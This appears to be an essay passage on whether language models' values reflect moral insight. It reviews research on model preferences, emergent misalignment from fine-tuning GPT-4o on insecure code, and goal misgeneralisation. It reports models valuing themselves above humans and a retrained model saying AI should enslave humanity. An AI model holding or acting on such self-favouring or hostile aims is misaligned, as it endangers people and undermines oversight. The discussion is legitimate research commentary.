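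Larger models had more coherent preferences. They expressed their preferences more confidently, and more consistently when the researchers reworded the question. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle of preferences like Maurice's. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

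Cycles are easier to avoid than this might suggest. A model that always chose the outcome with the shorter description would never produce a cycle, but nobody would say it valued short descriptions. Similarly, a model might be ranking outcomes by how favourably people write about them. The instructions also forced the models to choose, even when they might otherwise have said they had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values language models express in surveys can change with small differences in how the questions are presented. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the order and wording, but most of their evidence still concerns what models say they prefer.

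If the results reveal values, they fit Chappell's view better than Bentham's Bulldog's. The larger models were more coherent, but the researchers also found cases in which models valued themselves above humans, which we would not expect if the models were gaining moral insight.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable. Similar training explains this convergence more simply than the optimist's view, which also predicts it. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing and then reward them for similar behaviour. More capable models absorb that writing more thoroughly, so they would end up with similar values whether or not those values were correct. A group of models trained only on books written before 1500 would probably agree that the sun goes round the earth. New observations could correct that mistake,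 but they could not correct a mistake about what is worth wanting.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train models on writing from societies with very different values, make the models much more capable, and see whether their values converged. They would also have to prevent the models from learning human values through later feedback. If models that started with very different values reached the same goals by reasoning, shared data could not explain the agreement, although some other common bias might.

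Other experiments show how readily further training can change a model's apparent values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations that the training had not covered. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave human beings. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave no such answers.

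The training examples had not mentioned enslaving anyone. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than its flaws.

This result counts against the idea that people can adjust a model's goals one at a time because, in language models at least, a change to one kind of behaviour can spread to many others. That gives Railton some support, since it suggests that ethical attitudes are deeply entangled with the rest of what a model has learned. But the entanglement allowed a small amount of bad training to do more damage instead of protecting the model's good behaviour, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model's knowledge of ethics made the bad training less effective.

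In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why the effect is broad but uneven, so that a retrained model answers some questions much worse than others. In one such experiment, they varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, without clear success. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Some of the unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model had already learned. This fits the idea that a model's values come largely from patterns in its data, although it doesn't rule out that reasoning can also affect them.

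Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more optimistic. He discusses a simple agent that was supposed to learn to open chests with keys, but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He says any current language model could explain why collecting the keys is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

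Thorstad may be right about what ordinary training usually produces, and this gives some support to Aaronson's view that strange goals take effort. But a single refusal is weak evidence, and Dung expects even a machine that doesn't care whether an act is wrong to be able to explain why it is. Betley and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o, the same model that gave Thorstad good moral reasons for refusing. After training on 6,000 examples of bad code, it recommended enslaving humanity.
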